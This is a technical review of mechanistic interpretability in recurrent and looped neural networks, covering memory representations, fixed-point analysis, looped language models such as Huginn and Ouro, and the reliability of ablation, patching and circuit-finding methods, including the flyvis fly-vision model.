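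These experiments show how little nonlinearity some computations need, and they make its role easy to see. They don't show that an ordinary network would confine its switches to so few units, because the researchers imposed that restriction. The comparison at $P = 64$ suggests that it often would not. Even in the sparse networks, only the switch is localised to a unit, and the information stored between switches can still lie along directions that involve many units.

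Restricting a network's nonlinearity can make it easier to train as well as to interpret. On a task that required recalling eight symbols after 200 steps without input, networks with a single nonlinear unit often achieved perfect recall, and fully nonlinear networks did worst. One successful network used one of its two linear regions to read and write the symbols and the other to carry them through the delay. It held them in a long cycle of changing states, with no single direction representing a symbol throughout the delay, and could recover the sequence from this cycle when the recall signal arrived.

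### When a direction is not enough

Explanations based on directions usually assume that a stored item keeps the same direction, or at least has one. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found an exception in gated recurrent networks trained to read a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks distinguished positions in the sequence by magnitude rather than direction. The researchers call these "onion" representations because each token is a layer inside the previous one.

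Decimal numbers work in a similar way. A network could store the digits 3, 7 and 2 in one variable as $3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72$. The largest part identifies the first digit, and subtracting it reveals the next. All three digits lie along one axis, so no projection can isolate the 7. Adding 0.1 changes the 7 to 8, while adding 1 changes the 3 to 4. To edit a particular digit, a researcher needs to know its scale as well as the direction.

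Csordás and colleagues tested for this magnitude code by learning a scaling factor for every position and using it to predict and change individual tokens. Only this approach worked in the smallest networks, while larger ones also had linear representations. The magnitude code is a counterexample to the strong claim that networks represent everything as directions. Its appearance in the smallest networks suggests that limited space encourages it, and a large state-space model may need it less.

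Directions can also change as a memory gets older. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, studied networks that had to repeat each input after a delay of $k$ steps. In a linear network with input weights $w_x$ and recurrent weights $W_h$, an input of age $s$ lies along

$$w_s = W_h^{\,s}\,w_x.$$

The direction that represents an input depends on both what the input was and how long ago it arrived. If more ages matter than the state has dimensions, the directions for different ages can't all be perpendicular, which the researchers call temporal superposition.

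Suppose a state has two units, a new input enters along $(1, 0)$, and the recurrent weights rotate the state by 90° at every step. At ages 1, 2 and 3, the input lies along $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$. The network can output each input after a three-step delay by reading along $(0, -1)$. Inputs of age 0 or 2 then contribute nothing, and an input of age 1 contributes a negative amount, which a ReLU on the output turns into zero. Two units can therefore hold inputs of four different ages while the network outputs only the oldest.

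The scheme has two weaknesses. If the network holds inputs of ages 1 and 3 at the same time, they cancel and the output wrongly becomes zero. An input of age 7 has also turned a full circle since age 3 and points the same way again, so the network has to shrink old inputs as it turns them. Sharma and colleagues found that the best solution changed abruptly with how often inputs arrived. The directions from age 0 to age $k$ spanned about 90° when inputs were frequent and about 270° when they were rare, as in the example. The wider span used the half of the space that the ReLU ignores. Networks with nonlinear recurrence could also drop an input completely once they no longer needed it.

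They also gave a two-unit network five input features, some more important than others. With no delay, it represented all five. With a delay of one step it kept three, with two steps it kept two, and with three or more it kept only the most important. The network dropped features completely instead of remembering each for a shorter time, because a feature that disappears before its output is due doesn't improve performance. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), retaining $d$ features until a delay of $\tau$ means representing $d(\tau + 1)$ combinations of feature and age, so three features at a delay of one step require six.

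A probe trained to detect a word just after it is input may therefore fail five words later, even if the network's state still encodes the word perfectly. Steering along the original direction could also insert a new word instead of changing the old one. In a linear network, the directions for words of different ages are related by $W_h$, so a researcher who finds one can calculate the others. An input-dependent model such as Mamba-3 has no fixed sequence of directions, because it can rotate its state by a different amount at every token.

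Sharma and colleagues worked mainly with two units and unrelated inputs, and they assumed linear representation, but they also found the predicted arrangement in the best-performing of the 100-unit networks they trained on 75 features. Temporal superposition makes directions harder to find but is compatible with their existence. The onion result contradicts the idea that such directions exist in small networks, and other work suggests that memories may also lie on curved surfaces. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) found that networks that had to store a sequence of inputs had states on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The torus's curvature varied from place to place, and its shape changed during retrieval. On such a surface, a direction that changes one memory correctly may be wrong for another.

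### Choosing a point to linearise around

One difficulty with fixed-point analysis is choosing the fixed point. A network may have hundreds of them, and the search doesn't indicate which one describes the network's behaviour at a given moment. Researchers commonly take the one nearest the network's current state, but it may lie across a boundary where the dynamics change. Letting the network run until it settles doesn't always help either. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) let the states of trained navigation agents relax for extra steps under neutral feedback. After about 25 steps, the agent's position became harder to decode because the state had begun to move towards fixed points unrelated to the task.

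The threshold for accepting a point also affects the result. A state that moves by 0.001 per step has a $q$ of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and would fail a threshold of $10^{-10}$, but it takes 100 steps to move by 0.1 and could easily serve as a memory in a short task. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) calls a slow point a "ghost" if it attracts the state from every direction except the one along which the state slowly leaves. The state can stay near a ghost for a long time even though the ghost is not a fixed point. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) proposes a more flexible criterion, which accepts a point if the drift there is much smaller than the changes the linear approximation has to describe.

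The mathematical case for linearising around fixed points also has a gap when it comes to memory. Under the Hartman–Grobman theorem, a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation close to a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1. But an eigenvalue of 1 is what gives a system perfect memory. The 2021 paper on Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems acknowledges this problem but reports that it has not mattered much in practice. Trained networks usually have eigenvalues slightly below 1, so the theorem may apply, though over a region too small to be useful.

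Small errors also accumulate. When the same researchers ran the standard linear approximation forward for many steps, it diverged from the real network, so they had to correct it with the true state at every step, as earlier studies had done. An approximation that predicts one step well can therefore fail to explain a long computation. Jacobians computed along the state's actual path don't require choosing a fixed point, but they still describe only small changes.

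*Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* deals with both problems by training a second system alongside the recurrent network. An auxiliary network takes the current state and outputs a nearby point to linearise around. The second system updates its own state using the Jacobians at that point. Training rewards both systems for doing the task, and penalises them if their states differ or if the chosen points are not close to being fixed points. On the three-value memory task, the result had eight fixed points, one for each combination of values. The second system followed whole trials with much less error than the standard method, even when the standard method was corrected at every step.

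However, training in this way changes the network under study. When the researchers added the second system to a network that had already learned the memory task, this rearranged the network's fixed points. The method is therefore a good way to build a network that a switching linear model can explain, but it may not explain a network that is already trained.

### Transients, boundaries and high dimensions

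Some networks store past inputs in activity that keeps changing instead of settling at a fixed point. White studied linear networks of this kind in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* and found that their capacity grew with the size of the network. The recall task with a 200-step delay also produced a changing memory, and the rotating states in temporal superposition are another example. According to Sharma and colleagues, earlier work had found that tasks with a fixed delay tend to produce changing activity, while tasks with unpredictable delays tend to produce attractors. With a fixed delay, the memory can change on a schedule, but a stable memory helps when the network might have to respond at any time.

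In a linear network, the matrix of recurrent weights still describes these movements completely, but its eigenvalues alone may not. For example, if each unit in a chain passes its value to the next and keeps nothing, an input survives for as many steps as there are units, even though every eigenvalue is zero. In a nonlinear network, fixed points may reveal very little about such movements, as the noise-driven networks show. An account of a transient memory has to describe the path or the regions it passes through.

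Even when a network uses attractors, the fixed points alone don't show what would make it switch between them. The earlier memory unit, $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1})$, has stable fixed points at $-0.995$ and 0.995, and the unstable fixed point at 0 is the boundary between them. The small Jacobian at 0.995 doesn't show that a disturbance large enough to carry the state past zero will flip the memory. What such a network remembers after an ablation or patch depends on which side of the boundary the state ends up on.

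In a network with many units, the boundary is a surface with almost as many dimensions as the state. It usually consists of the states that flow towards a saddle, a fixed point that attracts in some directions and repels in others. In *Detecting invariant manifolds in ReLU-based RNNs*, Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2026) say that existing methods for tracing these surfaces effectively work only in systems of up to about five dimensions. Their algorithm uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each region. It starts at a saddle, where the eigenvectors give an exact flat piece of the surface. It then samples points on that piece, runs the network backwards until they enter neighbouring regions, fits a new, possibly curved piece there, and repeats.

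Running a network backwards requires every state to have only one possible predecessor. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, so Eisenmann and colleagues add a training penalty that encourages it. As with the switching linear model, the analysis works best on networks trained with the analysis in mind. The number of regions is also an obstacle, because a standard network of 100 ReLU units can have up to $2^{100}$. The network will probably visit only a tiny fraction of them, but the surface may extend through many more. An almost-linear network with two nonlinear units has at most four regions, however many units it has in total, so a researcher could trace the surface through all of them.

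## Language models that loop the same layers

A network can also feed its state back into itself without taking new input. The Sokoban agent does this when it runs its three layers three times before each move. Looped language models do it by applying one block of transformer layers repeatedly to its own output before they produce a token. This is recurrence in depth, whereas Mamba and LSTMs are recurrent over tokens. In a looped transformer, each token has its own state and attention can access earlier tokens on every pass, so the loop mainly adds computation, not memory.

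Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers turn the text into an encoding $e$. A block $R$ of four layers then starts from a random state $s_0$ and computes

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, r,$$

and two closing layers, the coda, turn $s_r$ into a prediction. With 32 passes, these eight layers do the work of $2 + 4\cdot 32 + 2 = 132$. Ouro, which *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced, has a simpler loop. The text enters once, as the starting state, and each of the four passes receives only the output of the one before. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call Huginn's design a re-read loop and Ouro's a carry loop.

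In either design, "layer 12" refers to more than one operation. In the 48-layer Ouro, layer 12 runs at depths 12, 60, 108 and 156, with the same weights but different inputs. A circuit diagram therefore has to specify the pass as well as the layer and the token, unless the layer does the same thing on every pass.

### One layer on several passes

There is good evidence that layers in looped language models behave similarly from pass to pass. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 passes and measured how far each layer's output was from its final value. Three re-read models (Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted into a loop) settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Once the block as a whole stops changing the state, each layer inside it receives the same input and gives the same output on every pass.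 Each layer then has its own fixed point, and the state repeats the same cycle through the layers.

Attention followed the same cycle, with each layer's attention pattern resembling its own pattern on other passes more than it resembled other layers' patterns. This held even in Ouro over the first eight passes. In most of the models, each pass also repeated the sequence of stages that a comparable ordinary transformer goes through once, such as mixing information between tokens and then refining the prediction. Ouro's stages drifted when it ran for far more passes than it was trained with.

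Olszowiec and colleagues examined individual attention heads in eight looped models. They used eight statistics to describe where each head attends, then divided the change in these statistics across passes by the difference between heads. A ratio near 0 means that a head's role is fixed, and a ratio near 1 means that a head differs from itself on another pass as much as it differs from other heads. The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.44, and about half of the change was a drift common to all heads. The test covers only the last layer of each block and measures where heads attend, not what they do with the information. *SpiralFormer* (2026) found larger changes concentrated in some heads, but its model processes text at a different resolution on each pass, so more change is expected.

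The same weights can nevertheless perform different operations. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained looped models to walk through graphs, then froze them and added a learned linear layer that modified the state entering the loop. This was enough to select which transition the loop made. Patching the attention patterns could reproduce the effect, so the added layer works partly through attention.

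These findings are compatible. Suppose a head always attends to the link that starts at the current node. If the state holds A, the head retrieves B, and if the next pass begins with B, it retrieves C. The head follows the same rule on every pass but performs a different step of the task each time, so a full description of it needs to include both the rule and the steps.

### Looking for one reasoning step per pass

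*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that looped models can use their hidden states to simulate chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. If each pass through the layers performed one step, researchers could localise each step to a specific pass.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Huginn using short arithmetic problems such as $2 \times 3 + 1$, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They decoded the state after each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix directly, and with the coda lens, which runs the state through the closing layers first. The two methods gave very different results after the fourth looped layer, where the logit lens produced words such as "friendships" and the coda lens produced digits.

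On 67 sums that Huginn answered correctly in 16 passes, the intermediate result did not emerge before the answer. Both rose quickly in the model's ranking of possible tokens, but the answer ranked higher. Their order reversed around the sixth pass in most examples, and Lu and colleagues leave this reversal for future work. Huginn may also be a poor test case, because it solved only 19% of the full set of sums. On the GSM8K maths problems, going from 4 to 32 passes raised its accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, compared with 24.9% when it wrote out its reasoning. The study only used decoding, so it can't rule out steps in a form that neither lens can decode.

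Steps do appear in small models trained on tasks that require them. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave models the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and asked which node lay a certain number of hops from a starting point. Their main looped model ran four layers eight times. On four-hop questions, linear probes could decode the nodes along the route one after another, a few layers apart, and the answer by layer 16, the end of the fourth pass. In an ordinary 32-layer transformer that had learned the task, none of these nodes was decodable in the first 25 layers, and all of them became decodable between layers 26 and 30.

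However, the looped models' pace depended on how many passes they had, so a given hop is not tied to a particular pass. The ordinary transformer also developed a staircase, though a less regular one, when training rewarded correct predictions at layers 8, 16 and 24. Looping therefore encourages gradual computation but is not necessary for it.

Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the model used these intermediate nodes. They took the state at the position where the model was about to answer and replaced it with the state from a run that started at another node. They report that the model relies on the intermediate nodes. The test localises the information to a pass and a token position, but not to a part of the state.

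Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, made a narrower patch. Their model ran a four-layer block six times and had learned a set of facts during training. Each question gave a starting entity and ten relations to follow, but not the entities in between. They located the entity the model had reached and, at one token, replaced only the part of the state that their probe associated with it. The later entities and the final answer changed accordingly.

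The control used a replacement from a question that had reached the same entity by a different route and had the same relations left to follow. The model still gave the original answer in over 99.5% of cases, so the patched part carries the current entity and little about how the model reached it. This is strong evidence that the entity is localised to a small set of directions at a particular token and pass, but it does not identify the layers or heads that retrieve the next entity.

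The pass on which a function occurs can also depend on training. In a separate experiment on single facts, Massoli and colleagues trained models with eight passes on biographies of invented people. Information about the facts reached 95% of its final level after about 3.8 passes in a model that had learned 20,000 biographies, and after about 6.7 in one that had learned 100,000. But when training rewarded correct answers on every pass, with a separate readout for each, nearly all the information was available after the first pass. A finding that recall happens on pass 6 may therefore reflect how the model was trained more than an order the computation has to follow.

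Larger language models show little sign of working through a sequence of steps on most tokens. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded when each model's preferred next token stopped changing. In six of their eight models, this happened on the first pass for 76–89% of answer tokens. Huginn was slower, with 33% fixed after one pass and 90% only after 8 to 11 of its 16 passes. Harder maths problems barely changed these patterns. The later passes still changed the output probabilities, and in those six models 73–88% of the total change came after the preferred token was fixed. Many tokens in any answer are easy to predict from the words before them, so an average over all tokens may hide the few that need several steps.

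### A puzzle solver with two states

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a looped transformer with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles instead of writing text. It has a high-level state and a low-level state that updates several times for each update to the high-level one, and the whole process repeats for up to 16 steps. Researchers can therefore ask whether each state has a distinct function.

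*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) concludes that the roles of the high-level and low-level states depend on the puzzle. On Sudoku, setting the high-level state to zero at the first step lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points, and doing so at the last step lowered it by 26.0. The paper interprets this as evidence that the state holds an increasingly complete solution. However, some of the increase would occur in any model that can recover from such damage, because it has fifteen steps to recover after the first step and none after the last. The freezing experiment is more convincing. Preventing the high-level state from changing after an early step lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the low-level state had a negligible effect.

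On mazes, zeroing the low-level state at any single step lowered the share of valid paths by at most 4.5 points. Replacing it with the low-level state from a different maze, at step 4 or later, lowered the share by 43 to 56 points. Judged by zeroing alone, this state would have seemed to hardly matter. Perhaps the model can rebuild a path from a blank state but continues with a wrong path if it receives one.

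An earlier study of HRM makes this explanation plausible. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that on hard Sudoku puzzles the model's state often lingers near a wrong solution, then either jumps to the right one or stays there. The model has several fixed points, some of them wrong. Varied training data, altered versions of each puzzle and several trained copies of the model gave it more chances to reach the right one, raising accuracy from 55.0% to 96.9%. HRM also fails to stay at some correct solutions. On puzzles with only a row or a single cell missing, it held a stable answer only about 75% of the time.

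Attempts to localise functions within HRM's states have been less successful. Probes detected Sudoku rule violations with about 88% accuracy, but removing the probes' directions did no more harm than removing random ones. Rodrigues and Kang also trained sparse autoencoders and deleted the 50 most active features, which lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, compared with 3.40 for 50 random features. They infer that the computation is distributed.

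That inference is weaker than it looks. In a version of HRM trained with gradients through its earlier steps, the two deletions lowered performance by 29.64 and 29.63 points. These nearly equal drops suggest that most of the damage had a common cause, possibly the errors an autoencoder introduces when it reconstructs a state. Separating this damage from the effect of losing features would require passing the state through the autoencoder with nothing deleted. The most active features also may not be the most important.

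### When later passes erase a patch

Convergence can make an important component look idle. Suppose a re-read loop has a single number as its state, and two components, A and B, contribute to each update:

$$s_i = \underbrace{0.3\,s_{i-1}}_{A} + \underbrace{0.2\,s_{i-1}}_{B} + 1,$$

where the 1 comes from the text. The state settles at 2. Ablating A on the last pass gives 1.4, a loss of 30%. Ablating A five passes earlier gives 1.98, a loss of under 1%, because every later pass halves the damage. Ablating A on *every* pass makes the state settle at 1.25 instead, a loss of more than a third. The component is identical in all three experiments.

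Near a fixed point of a real model, the eigenvalues of the whole block's Jacobian determine how quickly the effect of a small patch fades. Blayney and colleagues measured the linear part of the update in three ordinary models converted to loop their layers, and found that its largest eigenvalue was between 0.45 and 0.52. On its own, the linear part would shrink a displacement to about 2–4% of its original size in five passes, though the nonlinear part can strengthen or weaken this shrinking. They also trained small models in which they could set this eigenvalue. At 0.25, the stages of computation stayed the same far beyond the number of passes used in training, but at 1.0 they drifted.

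Olszowiec and colleagues tested the two kinds of loop by adding random noise to the starting state at the last token of the prompt. Noise four times as large as the state made every carry model produce broken or unrelated text. In re-read models, noise fifty times as large as the state left the rates of broken text and refusals about the same, although the wording of the answers often changed. The contrast agrees with the theory, but re-read models already start from random noise, so the experiment mostly gave them a larger version of the noise used in training. The result doesn't establish that they would erase a targeted patch made halfway through the loop.

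Repair doesn't require a fixed point either. Wang and Reid found it in Ouro, whose state doesn't settle. Attention may bring the removed content back from other tokens, whose states the researcher didn't change.

Some patches should have lasting effects even in a model that converges. A large patch may push the state towards a different fixed point, as the wrong paths in HRM's mazes may have done. A patch can also change something that the next pass uses immediately, like the entity in a chain of facts. Geiping and colleagues saw a few tokens in Huginn whose states circled in an orbit or drifted steadily in one direction. Moving a state along its orbit would change its timing, and later passes would not necessarily undo the change. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model could use a drift to count passes, but they did not test this by intervening. Blayney and colleagues report that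 the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point.

If an early patch has no effect on the answer, a researcher should therefore check how much of the patch's effect on the state remains a few passes later. If none remains, the experiment provides little evidence about the component, and the patch has to continue through the later passes. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) includes sustained patches, along with swaps between two passes of the same run, which can test whether a state works equally well at another point in the loop. Sustained patches give less precise information about timing, but this may not matter in a loop that has settled. In the example above, A contributes 0.6 on every pass once the state has reached 2, so its function isn't tied to a particular pass.

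## How far a circuit found in a recurrent network can be trusted

Researchers who look for a circuit usually have no known correct circuit to compare their result with. If a search stops at a small set of connections that works, they can't tell which important connections it missed. In *FlyHack*, Aashish Dhawan avoids this problem by using a recurrent network with so few kinds of connection that he can ablate each one in turn.

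The network is flyvis, a model of fruit fly motion vision that Lappalainen and colleagues released in 2024. Its wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between real neurons. Its 64 cell types repeat across 721 columns that sample the visual field, giving about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections. All connections from one cell type to another share a scaling factor, so there are only 604 connection classes. Training adjusted these factors, along with time constants and resting potentials, so that a decoder could estimate motion across the visual field from film clips. The release contains 50 trained networks. Dhawan ablated all 604 classes in the ten ranked best in the release and measured how much of each network's response to two moving patterns disappeared.

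### Four replacement values

He repeated the ablations with four different replacements for the missing current:

- nothing at all (zero);
- the connection's own average current during the same clip (the same-stimulus mean);
- its average current during six other clips, none of which moved in the tested direction (the held-out mean);
- its current at each moment while the network watched the other pattern (the counterfactual).

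The choice of replacement value had a large effect on the results. On average, only five to seven connections ranked among the 20 most important under all three methods (zero, held-out mean and counterfactual replacement). Suppose one connection delivers a current of 5.2 during the test clip and an average of 5 during other clips, while a second delivers 1 during the test clip and an average of 0 during the others. Suppose also that each unit of current has the same effect on the output. Zeroing removes 5.2 from the first connection and 1 from the second, so the first matters more. Held-out mean replacement removes only 0.2 from the first and 1 from the second, so the second matters more. Both rankings are correct, but zeroing also tests whether the network needs the steady part of the current, which doesn't depend on the clip.

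Edge attribution patching (EAP), the gradient estimate of each connection's effect, has to match the replacement too. For a connection class of strength $w_j$, Dhawan used

$$s_j = w_j\frac{\partial M}{\partial w_j} - \left\langle \frac{\partial M}{\partial x},\, r_j \right\rangle,$$

where $M$ is the response, $x$ is the input current to the neurons and $r_j$ is the replacement current. The first term estimates the effect of zeroing the connection, and the second subtracts the effect of the current that the replacement puts back.

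With the first term alone, EAP's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.126 with the true effects of held-out replacement, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The full formula raised the correlation to 0.872. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a connection from the true top 20 outranks one from the other 584, rose much less, from 0.933 to 0.970. The first term alone was therefore fairly good at picking out the most important connections, but its ordering of the full set was close to useless. Even the full formula placed only about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20.

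These are good results for a gradient method in a network with feedback. Flyvis may be an easy case, though, because detecting motion mostly requires comparing moments close together in time rather than holding the kind of stable memory that gradients tend to miss. The mismatch between score and intervention is not caused by feedback and can occur in any network.

### Important connections that do not form a circuit

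Dhawan then tested whether small sets of connections were sufficient. A set passed if, with every other connection set to zero, the network reproduced the normal direction and approximate strength of the decoded motion in at least six of eight clips. Greedy search, which adds whichever connection helps most at each step, found no passing set of 60 or fewer connections in any of the ten networks. When he added connections in order of their true individual effects, he needed a median of 320, more than half of the total. Adding them in the order given by EAP required all 604. More accurate estimates of individual effects would therefore not have produced a small sufficient set.

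Redundancy is one likely reason. Connections that back each other up all receive low scores, and a circuit that omits them all will fail. The greedy search had the same weakness, because it considered only connections with large individual effects. Feedforward networks also have backups, but feedback adds more, since a signal that misses a neuron on one step may reach it later through a longer loop.

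The ablations can also push the remaining neurons into states that they never normally enter, and feedback can amplify the change. Suppose a neuron receives a constant input of 1, excites itself with a strength of 1.2, and activates another neuron that inhibits it with a strength of 0.5. Ignoring the delay through the second neuron, its activity is

$$h_t = 1.2\,h_{t-1} - 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 1,$$

which settles at about 3.3. If a proposed circuit includes the excitation but leaves out the inhibition, the activity reaches 26 after ten steps and 187 after twenty. In a feedforward network, an error of this kind can grow only until it reaches the last layer. In a recurrent network it can keep growing for as long as the sequence lasts.

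Dhawan saw something similar on a more lenient test, which required a set of connections to retain at least 80% of the response to a single clip, with no upper limit. Greedy search passed this test with two to eight connections. But the responses of the highest-ranked sets ranged from below zero to more than three times normal, and in some cases over a thousand times. On the stricter test, these sets reproduced the response to at most two of the eight clips. Runaway feedback would explain the huge responses, though some normal responses were very small, which inflates any ratio.

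Feedback can also repair damage, as in the looped language models that settle to a fixed point, but ablating everything outside a circuit may remove the fixed point.

### Averages that leak the answer

Dhawan found compact circuits when he replaced the ablated currents with same-stimulus means. Greedy search then passed the eight-clip test in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But 13 of those 16 sets of connections contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the decoder, so they could not have used the input.

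The replacement currents had themselves given the decoder the answer. During a clip of rightward motion, connections from neurons that prefer rightward motion carry more current than usual. Replacing those currents with their averages for that clip gives the decoder the direction of motion even if the circuit does nothing. This leak is easy to miss in tests of single connections, where the two kinds of mean agreed on about 16 of the 20 most important connections. It becomes serious when a researcher replaces nearly all of the network's currents at once.

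The leak also gave the false impression that the attribution methods were especially likely to miss inhibitory connections. When the methods were judged against same-stimulus means, inhibitory connections made up 56–63% of the important connections they missed. With held-out means and matched scores, that share fell to 44–50%, close to the inhibitory share of all important connections (43–46%).

A transformer can leak information in the same way if a researcher averages an activation over the tokens of the prompt under study. A recurrent network can also leak information through its hidden state. If the ablation starts partway through a sequence, the circuit starts from a state that the full network computed, which may already contain the answer. Starting the ablation at the first step prevents this.

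### Right answers by unnatural routes

Even replacement values from real inputs can create states that never occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting, this is bound to happen if researchers patch single coordinates often enough. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, which includes the points (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin and therefore outside the circle, even though each coordinate has a value found in natural states.

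An unnatural state can produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four transformers. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them by pushing later layers out of their normal range. Turning the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Trained searches for a direction that would change the model's answer were especially vulnerable. On one task, 81–100% of their successes used the most detectable kinds of hidden pathway.

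On the same task, the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying these cases in all four models. A better check was to hold the later neurons within the ranges they show in normal runs with the same answer, then measure how much of the effect remained. This usually worked when individual neurons had left their ranges, but it was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal.

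It is less certain how often this happens without planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of trained search on one task. The check would have missed abnormal combinations of neuron values in all of these models. In a recurrent network, researchers would have to apply it at every step.

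Replacing the signals around a circuit can also distort comparisons between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size that four search methods had found in pretrained transformers. They measured how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's and how well it reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. In 13–24% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the closer match in probabilities reproduced the behaviour less well. This happened even though the replacement activations came from real prompts.

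Geng and colleagues then took 100 persistent reversals, half of them from models with known circuits, and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. This corrected the preference in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so some corrections may have been easy to find, but each had to hold on new prompts. Feedback probably makes this distortion worse, since a component that receives an altered input at one step also receives its own altered output at a later step.

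### Many circuits in one network

More than one circuit may pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a feedforward network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed the function perfectly on its own. On average, the neurons in each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 ways.

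The researchers also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that implement it. A network can compute exclusive or as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These algorithms have different intermediate steps, and an explanation of the network should establish which steps it uses. Interventions on the network's neurons agreed perfectly with both algorithms, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching the two algorithms to neurons.

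As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. The counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one dispensable neuron count separately. But choosing the simplest circuit still did not leave a single explanation. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but it matters a great deal for localisation, which is a claim about where a computation happens.

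Recurrence increases the number of candidate circuits. In a fully connected network of 100 units, a signal from one unit at step 1 can reach another at step 5 by a million routes, because it can pass through any of the 100 units at each of the three steps between. Recurrence also helps eliminate candidates, because a circuit that uses the same connections at every step can be tested unchanged on a sequence ten times as long. A circuit that worked by coincidence on the short sequence should often fail on the long one.

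Different circuits may implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from transformers that had to copy a token from earlier in a text. They varied how common the tokens were and ran each search three times on fresh data. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections found for a given range of token frequency appeared in all three runs. But a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's data as on its own.

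A difference between two circuit diagrams is weak evidence that the computations differ. The researchers took connections that appeared for only one range of token frequencies, and so looked specialised for rare or common tokens, and added them to the connections shared by every condition. Accuracy on other ranges rose by 81–97% as much as accuracy on the connections' own range. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Their tests detected a functional difference there, which shows that the tests could find separate mechanisms.

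The same work shows that many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the connections that the search chose. This shortcut raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points for the connections shared by every condition. It could be even more misleading in a recurrent network, because some of a component's outgoing connections lead back to it at later steps.

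### Different solutions in different networks

Training the same architecture again can also change the circuit. To measure this in flyvis, Dhawan recorded directly from the T4 and T5 cells, whose eight subtypes respond to motion in particular directions. He kept a core of 21 cell types, including T4 and T5, and added others by greedy search. A set passed if at least six of the eight subtypes stayed close to their usual preferred direction and kept at least half their usual selectivity.

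The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 networks, after a median of seven additions. One cell type, Mi1, appeared in all 25 successful sets, but the other members varied. The motion pathway known from anatomy passed in only four networks, although in 35 it did better than every random set of the same size that Dhawan tried.

Greedy search can miss a compact circuit, so the 25 failures do not prove that those networks lack one. The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the criterion ignored the strength of the response. When Dhawan rechecked six successful sets, requiring each subtype's response to be between half and twice its normal strength, only two passed.

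Silencing the T4 and T5 cells also affected the networks differently. In 40 networks, at most two of eight clips were still decoded correctly, while in two networks at least six were. A study of a single network could therefore have concluded either that these cells were essential or that they were largely dispensable. Some of the damage may have come from removing eight of the decoder's 34 inputs. Dhawan detected no association between these differences and the networks' performance, so choosing the best-performing network would not show which account is right.

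Recurrent networks trained on laboratory tasks also vary, but within limits. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) traced varied behaviour on the same task to a handful of mechanisms. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, some structures depended on how training started, but the neurons that generated the slowest rhythm stayed relatively independent in most runs.

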